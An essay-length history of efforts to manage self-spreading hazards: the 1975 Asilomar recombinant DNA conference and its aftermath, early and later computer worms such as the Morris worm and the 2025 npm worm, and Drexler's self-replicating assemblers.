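Berg's restraint applied only to his own laboratory, and the work was becoming much easier. The first method of joining DNA needed six enzymes, and probably no other laboratory had all six. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on any DNA it cuts, so pieces from different sources readily join. Mertz thought a bright high school student might now be able to join DNA.

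In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used EcoRI to combine two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics, and grew the combined plasmid in *E. coli*. Boyer described the work that June at a Gordon Conference, an informal scientific meeting. Two participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, those still present voted to send a letter asking the US National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. They also voted to publish the letter, which *Science* printed in September.

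The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. Cohen had meanwhile been receiving requests for his plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some came from scientists planning the kind of tumor-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg said he was "really shocked". The episode shows that one person's caution has limited effect once a technique is easy to use, because the danger then depends on the least cautious laboratory that can use it.

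Berg's group met for a day in April 1974 and published its recommendations in July. It asked scientists throughout the world to join a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiment. One was making plasmids that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other was linking DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The group also asked researchers to think carefully before putting any animal DNA into bacteria, and called for an international conference. The group's main worry, as quoted in *Trust in Science*, was that such work could create infectious DNA "whose biological properties cannot be completely predicted in advance".

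The letter had no legal force, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study written for comparison with work on AI safety, found that everyone complied. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, stopped experiments he had already begun and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits. The field's small size surely helped. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public that "a very tiny number of people" could do such work at the time (*50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, 2025).

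### Three and a half days at Asilomar

The conference met from February 24 to 27, 1975, at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. Most were molecular biologists, and Berg decided the final list himself.

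The organizers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings off the conference agenda. Some biologists objected that this was too narrow. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone, and asked them to continue the pause until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

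The participants discussed safety at length, and often angrily. A panel led by Richard Novick proposed a detailed and strict classification of experiments with bacteria. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal epidemics, asked the panel's members to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted they had too little. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the July letter but now called for an end to the pause, without the panel's categorical restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, of the Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone believed the work carried absolutely no hazard.

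The virus panel was much more relaxed and thought that most experiments could go ahead under existing rules for tumor viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, who had been studying natural hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus, dissented. He wanted nobody to put animal-virus DNA into bacteria until safer strains were ready. The next day the panel amended its report to move toward his position.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained negligence, workers' compensation and the powers of federal agencies. One of them, Alexander Capron, told the scientists to expect government regulation. Fredrickson thinks the session made them more determined to reach their own agreement. The organizers stayed up that night drafting a statement, and the participants spent the last morning arguing over it. Brenner proposed a vote on the words "the pause is over", provided that work continued with suitable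 safeguards, and nearly everyone agreed.

Berg called the final vote as the lunch bell rang. An observer counted about four hands against. Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on bacteria, voted no. Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky later said they had also voted no, which would make five. Lederberg had warned that the recommendations might become law, while Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose final wording he had not seen.

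### Matching the barrier to the risk

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) argued that researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. They acknowledged that the first estimates would be "difficult and intuitive", and recommended starting with strict rules and adjusting them as knowledge improved.

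| Level of risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that creates droplets |
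| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inward, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work that might create an organism able to cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |
| Deferred | DNA from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, large cultures that might make harmful products | Not to be done yet |

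The scientists ranked DNA from mammals as riskier than DNA from frogs because they thought it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. This was a reasonable guess, but they had little other evidence. Fredrickson points out that they restricted the very experiments that would eventually provide it.

Air locks and cabinets reduce the number of bacteria that escape but have no effect on those that do. If the reproduction number R is above one outside the laboratory, a single leak may be enough for the bacteria to spread. *Biological containment*, the conference's most original contribution, lowers R by using bacteria, plasmids and phages that cannot live or spread outside the laboratory. According to the summary statement, it was expected to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Brenner's session on the idea led a group of phage specialists to spend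 the night designing a safer phage.

The NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA first met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines, issued in the summer of 1976, defined four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists work through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. There were also three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. EK2 and EK3 meant K-12 that researchers had weakened further, for instance by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature.

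For EK2, the NIH required that no more than about one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. A milliliter of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so spilling one would leave about ten survivors. Spilling ten liters would leave about 100,000, which helps explain why the rules treated large cultures separately. Curtiss built the first strain to meet this standard. Crippling *E. coli* was harder than the optimists at Asilomar had expected, and the work took him well over a year.

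### Cambridge and Congress

The guidelines satisfied few people outside the field. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research while a citizens' board studied the question. The board included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. None of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead under the NIH's rules, with a few additions. The council agreed the next month.

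The board's members had no careers in molecular biology to protect, yet after hearing both sides they reached a conclusion close to the scientists'. This is some evidence that the 1976 rules were not simply the most lenient that biologists could get away with. However, the board was judging whether the rules were acceptable and could not test whether the hazard was real.

Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and more than 100 witnesses testified, but no bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The guidelines therefore bound only institutions that took federal money, and private companies could choose whether to follow them. Fifty-one companies had voluntarily registered their safety committees with the NIH by 1983.

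### How biologists tested the hazard

Much of the reassurance came from the weakness of K-12. At Asilomar, Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, had presented experimental evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Novick's panel had also considered whether the strain could become dangerous, but Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for people to absorb the reasoning. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists reviewed the same issues at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into a dangerous germ.

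Recent experiments in mice largely fit that picture. *Dynamic Spread of Antibiotic Resistance Determinants by Conjugation* (2025) compared a laboratory strain of *E. coli* with one taken from human infants, in mice that carried human gut bacteria. The infants' strain persisted longer. But *Assessing the viability of transplanted gut microbiota by sequential tagging* (2019) found that about 14% of K-12 cells were still alive in mice six hours after researchers fed them the bacteria, a higher share than for the probiotic strain tested alongside it. K-12 can thus pass through an animal alive and may have time to transfer a plasmid, even if it seldom settles there. Its poor survival makes an epidemic much less likely but does not rule one out.

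A discovery in 1977 made another step in the feared chain of events less likely. Working partly with recombinant DNA, researchers found that animal genes contain stretches of DNA, called introns, that a cell has to edit out before it can make a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so most animal genes copied straight from the chromosome would not work in them.

The most direct test used polyoma, a mouse virus related to SV40. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH put polyoma DNA into K-12 in a maximum-containment laboratory and published their results in 1979. Polyoma infects mice very easily, and infected mice produce antibodies that show up in a blood test, so the experiment should have detected a working tumor virus if bacteria could deliver one to an animal.

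The researchers fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. When the viral DNA was in a plasmid, no mouse became infected. Phages carrying it could cause infection, but even the most active were at least ten million times less infectious than polyoma itself.

The injections are the more informative half of the experiment because they put bacteria straight into the body, so the result did not depend on whether K-12 could survive in the gut. Even then, the viral DNA in plasmids did not get from the bacteria into the animal's cells in working order. That barrier would presumably also protect someone whose own, hardier gut bacteria had picked up the plasmid. The phage result shows that the route was not completely closed, as critics said at the time, but it was still much less likely to cause a polyoma infection than exposure to the virus itself, which mice encounter in nature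 anyway. The tests could not settle whether a bacterium might do harm by making a toxin or a hormone, since polyoma does its damage by infecting cells.

### Loosening the rules

The NIH issued the first major revision of its guidelines in December 1978, shortly before the polyoma results appeared in print. The revision lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least worrying classes. It also expanded the national advisory committee from 14 members, all scientists, to 25, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, the environment, public health or similar fields. Each university's safety committee now had to include at least two people from outside the institution.

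The revision also let anyone propose further changes, which the NIH would publish for comment and the advisory committee would vote on in an open meeting. Officials amended the rules about every three months up to August 1982, mostly to exempt more experiments or require less containment. Several companies voluntarily asked for and got approval to grow more than ten liters of bacteria to make human insulin or growth hormone.

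According to Talbot, by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without one demonstrated hazard. Talbot was an NIH official and Fredrickson directed the agency when it issued and revised the guidelines, so neither is a neutral source. But work on that scale would have given critics many chances to find a counterexample.

### Three verdicts

At the 2025 anniversary meeting, which he helped to organize, the historian Luis Campos said that people remember Asilomar as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, or a self-serving attempt by an elite to escape regulation (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). Berg's own view is close to the first, Watson's to the second, and that of several historians to the third.

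Berg came to believe that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks but had been right to be careful. The evidence strongly supports him on the risks. The absence of accidents before 1978 proves little, because strict precautions were in force. But biologists then relaxed them step by step while doing far more experiments, and still no epidemic came. For K-12 and ordinary genes, then, the warning was not self-defeating, because there was no epidemic for the precautions to prevent. The years without an epidemic are much weaker evidence about the experiments that Asilomar deferred, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, because strict containment continued for them. Decades later, the dispute over gain-of-function research again concerned experiments with dangerous microbes.

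Whether caution was right depends on what people knew in 1974, and Fredrickson insists that nobody may use later safety as evidence. By that standard, Berg has a good case. Laboratory staff were clearly being exposed to what they worked with, the technique was spreading fast, and any harm would have been hard to notice or reverse. The full pause lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments. Under the rules that followed, researchers still had bacteria making a human hormone, somatostatin, by 1977, and insulin soon after.

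Watson regarded the whole alarm as a mistake and regretted having joined it. His best evidence is that some reassuring facts were available early. The millions who had received SV40 in their polio vaccine showed no excess of cancer, and Anderson and Smith presented their results on K-12 at Asilomar itself. A calmer meeting with more experts in gut infections might have reached the Falmouth conclusion two years sooner. Those two years slowed the work of researchers who had to queue for scarce high-containment laboratories.

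But Singer's question to Watson was fair. Watson had shared the worry in July 1974, and little evidence had emerged by February. He had also taken laboratory risks seriously in 1973, when a Yale scientist suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for the sake of progress against cancer. Watson replied that he could not accept those deaths so easily, because the victims might have nothing to do with the research. He turned out to be right that the danger of recombinant DNA was small, but he had made up his mind before the polyoma tests and the discovery of introns, which provided much of the evidence.

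The historian Susan Wright makes a different complaint in *Molecular Politics* (1994), that a small group of scientists narrowed a wide set of questions to one they could answer comfortably, whether K-12 could start an epidemic, and then presented their answer as the scientific consensus. The historian Charles Weiner similarly wrote that the Asilomar meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends", a remark quoted more recently by GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops.

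Much of the record supports this. The organizers chose the participants, set the agenda and drafted the conclusions. The meeting never got to one section of the conclusions, which seems to have dealt with how to check that laboratories complied. Commercial interests were also growing. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Yi reports that Berg knew of the plan but had reservations about patenting academic work. Yi also reports that scientists in San Francisco later broke the NIH's rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

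Falmouth is Wright's best example. The workshop's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, told the NIH that participants had agreed unanimously that K-12 could not become an *epidemic* pathogen. In an account six years later, Talbot omitted the word "epidemic" and said that K-12 simply could not become a pathogen. The difference matters to a laboratory worker, who can fall ill without starting an epidemic. Some participants also protested that the meeting had not settled whether K-12 could pass its new DNA to tougher strains.

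These are serious faults in how scientists reached and reported their conclusion, but they do not make it false. A small group with an interest in the answer can still get it right, and the polyoma tests and the years of looser rules are evidence that does not depend on who was in the room. Wright's criticism is stronger on the questions the group left out. Because weapons were excluded, the best-known safety meeting in biology did not address people who might want an organism to spread. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told Grace that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones, so the omission may have done little harm by 2015, but that could change.

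### What the 2025 meeting concluded

About 300 people gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. They included social scientists, artists, officials and 60 younger researchers as well as biologists. This time the program included weapons, along with AI, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and synthetic cells, including mirror bacteria, which a later section discusses. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, described a meeting with too much going on for any one person to follow.

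Over the next three months, the participants wrote 27 separate "entreaties" rather than agreeing on a single statement, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Each needed the support of only 10% of attendees. One condemns biological weapons, another proposes ways to assess the hazards of deliberately released organisms, and a third suggests levels of access to the data behind biological AI models, analogous to laboratory containment levels. Abugu (2025), who took part, came away convinced that ethics and equity had to be central to biotechnology.

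Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that the newer documents are weaker in kind because they are entreaties, which ask others to act and don't bind the people who sign them. In 1975 the scientists made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into rules. The criticism is fair, but the task has also become harder. A few laboratories could agree in 1975 to keep their bacteria inside the lab, whereas farmers now spread engineered nitrogen-fixing bacteria over millions of acres. Imperiale doubts that a meeting like the first one could happen again, because the tools are cheap and widely available.

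Participants had a recent example of the problem. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates DNA sequences, had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data as a precaution. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had added them back and posted the result online.

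## Computer worms: from early warnings to programs that did escape, 1975–2026

The British novelist John Brunner published *The Shockwave Rider* in 1975, the year of the Asilomar conference. In the novel, a fugitive releases a "tapeworm", a program that spreads through a national computer network and that nobody can remove without destroying the network. Recombinant bacteria never caused the epidemic that biologists had feared, but self-copying programs did escape, first by accident in a research laboratory and then many times on the open internet.

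A *worm* is a program that runs on its own and sends working copies of itself to other machines. A *virus* is code that adds itself to other programs and runs only when someone runs one of them. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, used these definitions in 1989. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), he reported that most of the field had adopted them, although journalists still called both viruses. A worm can spread faster than a virus because it can make its next copy within seconds, without a person having to start an infected program.

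### The Xerox worm

Others had the idea before Brunner. Gregory Benford, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, told Spafford that he and his colleagues had noticed faulty code copying itself among the laboratory's computers. They tried writing such programs and found it surprisingly easy. In May 1970 Benford published a story about a program called Virus and a second program, Vaccine, that people could buy to defeat it. In a 1972 novel by David Gerrold, noise on a telephone line alters a similar program, and its vaccine stops working.

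In the late 1970s John Shoch and Jon Hupp, at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, borrowed Brunner's word for a useful kind of program. The center had more than 100 small computers on one network, and many were idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a worm as one computation spread over several machines, each running a "segment". The segments regularly reported to each other. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed, found an idle machine and copied the program onto it.

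The worm was supposed to replace each lost segment with exactly one new one, so it should have stayed the same size. But it could grow if it replaced segments that were still running. For example, if a worm had two segments at opposite ends of a cable and someone disconnected the cable in the middle, each segment would start a replacement for the other, leaving two worms.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and the next morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. Some of the computers were in locked rooms. When they restarted one of the crashed machines, the worm loaded onto it and it crashed again. They guessed that a copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines. The damaged copy crashed every computer it reached, which left the worm a segment short, so it searched for another computer.

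Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop. They sent a special message over the network that halted every worm, leaving about 100 dead machines around the building. Afterwards they added a monitoring program that could shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew too large, and later worms ran for weeks without trouble.

Shoch and Hupp had called Brunner's unstoppable tapeworm "quite beyond our current capabilities", but they had prepared for something like it because of a concern they described as "ill-formed but very real". Unlike later defenders, they also had computers that could not be taken over from outside while running a program. The worm could use an idle computer only after that computer accepted a request to restart.

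### Fred Cohen's experiments

In November 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, spent eight hours writing a virus for a seminar on computer security. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) describes five trials that he ran on a shared computer with the administrators' permission, carrying out every infection by hand. Each time the virus gave him complete control of the system in under an hour, and once in less than five minutes. It spread even to users who knew about the attack.

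The following summer Cohen tried a virus on a computer that enforced military-style secrecy. Its rules let information flow from less secret levels to more secret ones but not back down. This protects secrets, but it also allowed his virus to spread from the least secret level to the most secret. He had never used that type of computer and needed 18 hours on it to produce the first infection.

Cohen warned that a virus could eventually reach everyone connected by a chain of sharing, because each user's infected programs could infect the next user's. He compared a virus set to strike on a certain date to a disease that infects everyone unnoticed and then kills them all at the same moment. He wrote that if such a virus spread through the world's computers, it would probably stop most computer use for a significant period. The only policy he could prove safe was complete isolation, which he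 considered unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work.

### Why no program can detect every virus

Cohen also proved a limit on defense. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, begins by supposing that someone has a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always reports correctly whether that program is a virus. An attacker could then write a program, here called C, that runs D on C itself and acts on the result:

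- If D reports that C is a virus, C does nothing. C therefore infects no other program and is not a virus, so D is wrong.
- If D reports that C is not a virus, C infects other programs. C is therefore a virus, and D is wrong again.

Since D fails in both cases, no perfect detector can exist. The argument resembles Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish running.

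The proof shows only that no detector can be right about every possible program. C defeats only the detector it contains, and a different detector could classify C correctly. Cohen pointed out that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it. His example virus began with the number 1234567, so a scanner could look for that number. The attacker could then change the number and the defender could change the scanner, and Cohen expected this contest to continue with no certain winner. A detector can also catch every virus if its users tolerate false alarms. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that defenders should aim for methods that work well in practice.

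The theorem also does not show that a virus will spread forever. Suppose that each copy of a virus would infect four programs if nobody interfered. An imperfect scanner that blocks more than three quarters of those infections would bring the reproduction number below one, and the virus would die out. Removal is harder on a busy system, because a cleaned program can be reinfected. Cohen thought that administrators would have to clean faster than the virus spread, or interrupt some of the computer's services while they worked.

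Few computer administrators welcomed Cohen's research. After his first five trials, the administrators banned all further security experiments on their system, including some that might have strengthened its passwords. Cohen then spent months negotiating for tests on other computers, where the security officer refused even to read his proposals. The administrators had reason to worry about running self-copying programs on machines that other people needed. But they also refused to let him study activity records with the private details removed, even though studying them could not have infected anything.

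About three years after his 1984 paper, Cohen asked the National Science Foundation for money to study countermeasures. In *Decades after creation, viruses defy cure*, the journalist Robert Lemos (2003) quotes Cohen as recalling that the agency found the subject not "of current interest". A worm spread across the internet in 1988, about a year after his request.

### The night of November 2, 1988

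The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, companies and government laboratories that did research. Robert T. Morris was a graduate student at Cornell University, and his father was chief scientist of the U.S. government's National Computer Security Center. Morris had written a worm that could break into two common types of computer running Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system. It exploited flaws in standard network software, weak passwords, and settings that let one computer accept logins from another without a password.

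Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, describe the event as seen from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where they helped analyze the program. According to records at Cornell, it started there at about 5:02 p.m. and reached a second Cornell machine two minutes later, although some investigators thought that Morris had launched it from a computer at MIT. It reached Stanford by 9 p.m. and Berkeley, Princeton, Maryland and Utah before midnight.

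The worm did harm because copies piled up on the same machines until little computing power was left for anything else. Administrators measure how busy a machine is by its load, roughly the number of processes waiting for a turn. On one machine at Utah, the load rose to 100, when it was normally below 10. Princeton's main computer crashed after its load reached 68. The worm deleted nothing and left no hidden damage for later.

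Morris had tried to prevent this. A newly arrived copy was supposed to check whether another was already running, and if so, one of the two, chosen at random, would quit. But one copy in seven skipped the check and ran indefinitely. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) suggests that Morris may have added this exception to stop defenders from using a fake copy to make the real ones quit.

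Only one copy in seven skipped the check for an existing infection, but these copies accumulated because machines received the worm repeatedly. A computer in the physics department at the University of Chicago recorded more than 225 attempted infections from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If a vulnerable machine had received slightly fewer, 210 copies at a steady 28 an hour, four an hour would have skipped the check and stayed. By 7:30, 30 of them would have been running, compared with a single copy if the check had always worked. After five arrivals, the chance that at least one copy would stay permanently would already have been better than even.

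The other 180 copies also added to the load, because a copy that had lost the random draw kept guessing passwords for a while before it quit. If each took 15 minutes to quit, about six more would be running at any moment. Every copy attacked other machines in its own random order. A computer with 30 copies might therefore send out infections up to 30 times as fast as one with a single copy, and its neighbors would accumulate copies faster too.

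Spafford thinks the override was probably the main cause of the overloading. Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on faults in the check itself. If several copies arrived within a few seconds, most of them never detected each other. The check could also run out of time on a busy machine, so it worked worst on machines that already had too many copies.

These mistakes also led to the worm's discovery. Berkeley's staff noticed an unusual load soon after the first infection there, and Eichin and Rochlis call the reinfection flaws critical to the worm's "failure". If the worm had run only one unobtrusive copy on each machine, it might have spread for much longer before anyone investigated.

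Unlike Shoch and Hupp, Morris had included no way to stop his program. He called a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who at 3:34 a.m. anonymously posted a warning with three steps for blocking the worm. For more than a day, hardly anyone saw the warning. The worm escaped in the strict sense, since it kept spreading after Morris had tried to get help to stop it.

### Where the figure of 6,000 machines comes from

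Most accounts say that the worm infected about 6,000 of the internet's 60,000 computers, a figure based on a guess rather than a count. The 60,000 came from a talk that Mark Lottor, a network specialist, had given to internet engineers in October. On the evening after the worm's release, two MIT officials gave a Boston television crew Lottor's total and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's own 2,000 computers. Eichin and Rochlis admit that this percentage was "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole internet, and some then reported the result as "at least 6,000".

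The number soon became semi-official. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, says the worm infected up to 6,000 computers. Elsewhere, the report adds the word "reportedly".

Infection rates also varied widely between sites. At SRI, a research institute in California, staff shut down about 120 machines, of which between a third and a half had the worm. At the University of Pennsylvania, all the machines the worm attacked were immune. Spafford first estimated that the worm had infected less than 5% of the internet, or fewer than 3,000 machines, and in 2003 he gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000. The evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than a few thousand.

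### How volunteers stopped it, and why disconnecting slowed them

Nobody was in charge of defending the internet. Just before 6 a.m. on November 3, less than 13 hours after the worm's release, Keith Bostic at Berkeley posted the first partial fix. Spafford forwarded it to other administrators and set up a mailing list that grew to more than 300 people. By that evening, a group at Purdue had found a simple change that kept the worm out, and Berkeley had posted repairs for the software flaws. Teams at MIT and Berkeley worked through the night to reconstruct the worm's code, partly to check that it would not destroy anything later.

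Many administrators had meanwhile shut off electronic mail because the worm seemed to arrive that way. The worm kept spreading by other routes, but fixes sent by mail could no longer get through. Sites that relayed mail for others also cut off everyone who depended on them. Sudduth's warning sat for about 20 hours at a relay that was off the network for most of the crisis. A message that Spafford sent at 8:18 a.m. reached the University of Maryland at 9 p.m.

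Eichin and Rochlis acknowledge that disconnecting completely kept the worm out of a site. Unlike isolation in most epidemics, though, it could prolong the outbreak elsewhere, because the network that spread the worm also carried the fixes. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected, which let them exchange their findings. People also used the telephone, but few knew whom to call at another university at three in the morning.

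The disruption was shorter than some later accounts suggest. In a message to the security mailing list Bugtraq, Metzger (1998) recalled that Bellcore, a telephone research company, shut down most of its network that morning and had most of it running again that evening. GAO found that experts had removed the worm from most sites within two days. A few sites stayed off the network for more than three weeks because their staff doubted that it was safe. Attempts by stray copies of the worm to infect machines continued until early December.

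### The emergency team and the trial

On November 8, about 50 people met at the National Computer Security Center to review the incident. They concluded that friendships among Unix specialists, rather than any official procedure, had stopped the worm, and they recommended a permanent crisis center. The Defense Department's research agency founded one, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, only after an intruder broke into a military network three weeks later. CERT at first covered only two of the internet's networks, and its staff hoped the others would form their own teams.

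In the summer of 1989, GAO warned that the internet was still vulnerable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*, GAO said lax security had made the worm outbreak worse and wanted the White House science adviser to oversee protection. GAO also said the worm had done no permanent damage, but that a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive.

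Morris's lawyers argued that he had not meant to cause damage, but a federal court convicted him of a felony in January 1990. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,500. Cleaning up had cost between $200 and $53,000 per site, according to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*. Morris lost his appeal. He later finished a doctorate at Harvard and became a professor at MIT. According to Spafford, Morris has never publicly explained his motive. Spafford thinks in hindsight that the court was right not to send him to prison, but doubts that the conviction deterred many others.

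### Whether the lesson held

Fifteen years after the worm, Spafford concluded that computer professionals had "failed to learn" from it. The three weaknesses Morris had used were all still common: careless programming, misplaced trust between machines and unsafe default settings. In 1988 about one new virus had appeared each month, and by 2003 companies were reporting more than ten new malicious programs a day. Attackers regularly broke into computers through flaws for which manufacturers had released fixes months earlier. Spafford also complained that CERT often published its warnings weeks after volunteers had circulated theirs.

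Two outbreaks from those years support him. The Code Red worm appeared on July 13, 2001, and spread slowly at first because a programming mistake made every copy try the same sequence of addresses. Six days later someone released a version without the mistake, and it infected about 300,000 machines. This small correction turned a minor nuisance into a worldwide outbreak, much as GAO had feared.

The Slammer worm of January 25, 2003, spread far faster. Researchers who reconstructed the outbreak found that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The worm slowed down as its own traffic clogged the networks, but it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all. The people fighting the Morris worm had needed most of a night to post their first fix. Against Slammer, people could do almost nothing until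 the spread was nearly over, and the only good defense was to have already installed the patch Microsoft had released six months earlier.

In September 2025 a worm spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript code packages. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to the programmer's other packages, which could then infect anyone who installed them. It reached more than 500 packages before npm's owner, GitHub, removed them. A second version infected hundreds more that November and exposed stolen keys in thousands of online code collections. The worm relied on people's trust in code from familiar authors, a modern form of the misplaced trust that Spafford had listed in 1988 and again in 2003.

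### Why the outbreaks ended

Brunner and Cohen were right that programs could spread beyond their creators' control, but so far the worst effects have not lasted as long as they predicted. No worm has forced people to demolish a network or stopped most of the world's computers.

One reason is that worms run out of machines to infect. Each worm needs particular flaws in particular software, and most computers do not have them. Eichin and Rochlis observed that most of the internet was never in danger in 1988, and recommended more variety in software. Spafford argued in 2003 that variety had since declined because so many people used Microsoft's products, while some experts quoted by eWeek thought the internet was too varied for one worm to overrun. The outbreaks give some support to the experts quoted by eWeek. Code Red and Slammer infected many more machines than Morris's worm, but each reached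 far less than 1% of the internet.

People can also change computers much faster than human bodies. Once someone has written a repair for a flaw, anyone can copy it, and a repaired machine is immune to every copy of the worm that depends on that flaw. Slammer existed only in a computer's working memory, so restarting the machine removed it, and network operators could block the traffic it used. The npm worm spread through a library controlled by one company, which could delete infected packages for everyone.

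Defenders were sometimes just lucky. Code Red was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of the month, and Slammer carried no instructions to destroy data. Some worms also persisted after the crisis had passed. In the months after Code Red's release, one laboratory in Berkeley recorded attacks from 139,000 different machines infected with the original family, because many owners had never installed the patch.

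The worms in these outbreaks also carried a fixed set of attack methods, so closing a few security holes was enough to stop them. Cohen had already considered viruses that change their own code to avoid detection, but a program that could find new holes as it spread would be much harder to contain. Such a program has become more likely now that AI agents have broken into outside systems, as a later section describes.

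## Self-replicating nanomachines, 1986–2004, and mirror bacteria since 2024

In 1986 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described self-copying machines that might be able to feed on almost anything alive, whereas a computer worm can infect only machines with a particular flaw. His book *Engines of Creation* dealt mainly with the potential benefits of tiny machines and introduced many readers to *nanotechnology*, technology on the scale of nanometers (billionths of a meter).

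Drexler complained that manufacturers still handle atoms "in unruly herds". He proposed machines called *assemblers*, which would build objects almost atom by atom, holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place to bond. One assembler working alone would be too slow to be useful, so Drexler proposed that assemblers build more assemblers. The chemist Richard Smalley later calculated that even at a billion atoms a second, a single assembler would need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of material.

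### Sixty-nine billion machines in ten hours

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint Drexler's calculation. He estimated that a self-copying machine would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and assumed a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms a second, it would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 rounds of copying. Every machine copies itself in each round, so the number doubles 36 times:

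2^36 ≈ 69 billion

If the machines were mostly carbon, all 69 billion together would weigh about 1.4 milligrams. Drexler estimated that if they kept doubling, they would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two, although he added that they would run out of chemicals long before that.

By the same calculation, the descendants of a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes would also outweigh the Earth in under two days if nothing limited their growth. Bacteria have been dividing for more than three billion years without doing so. How far something spreads therefore depends less on how fast it copies itself than on what it can eat and what destroys it.

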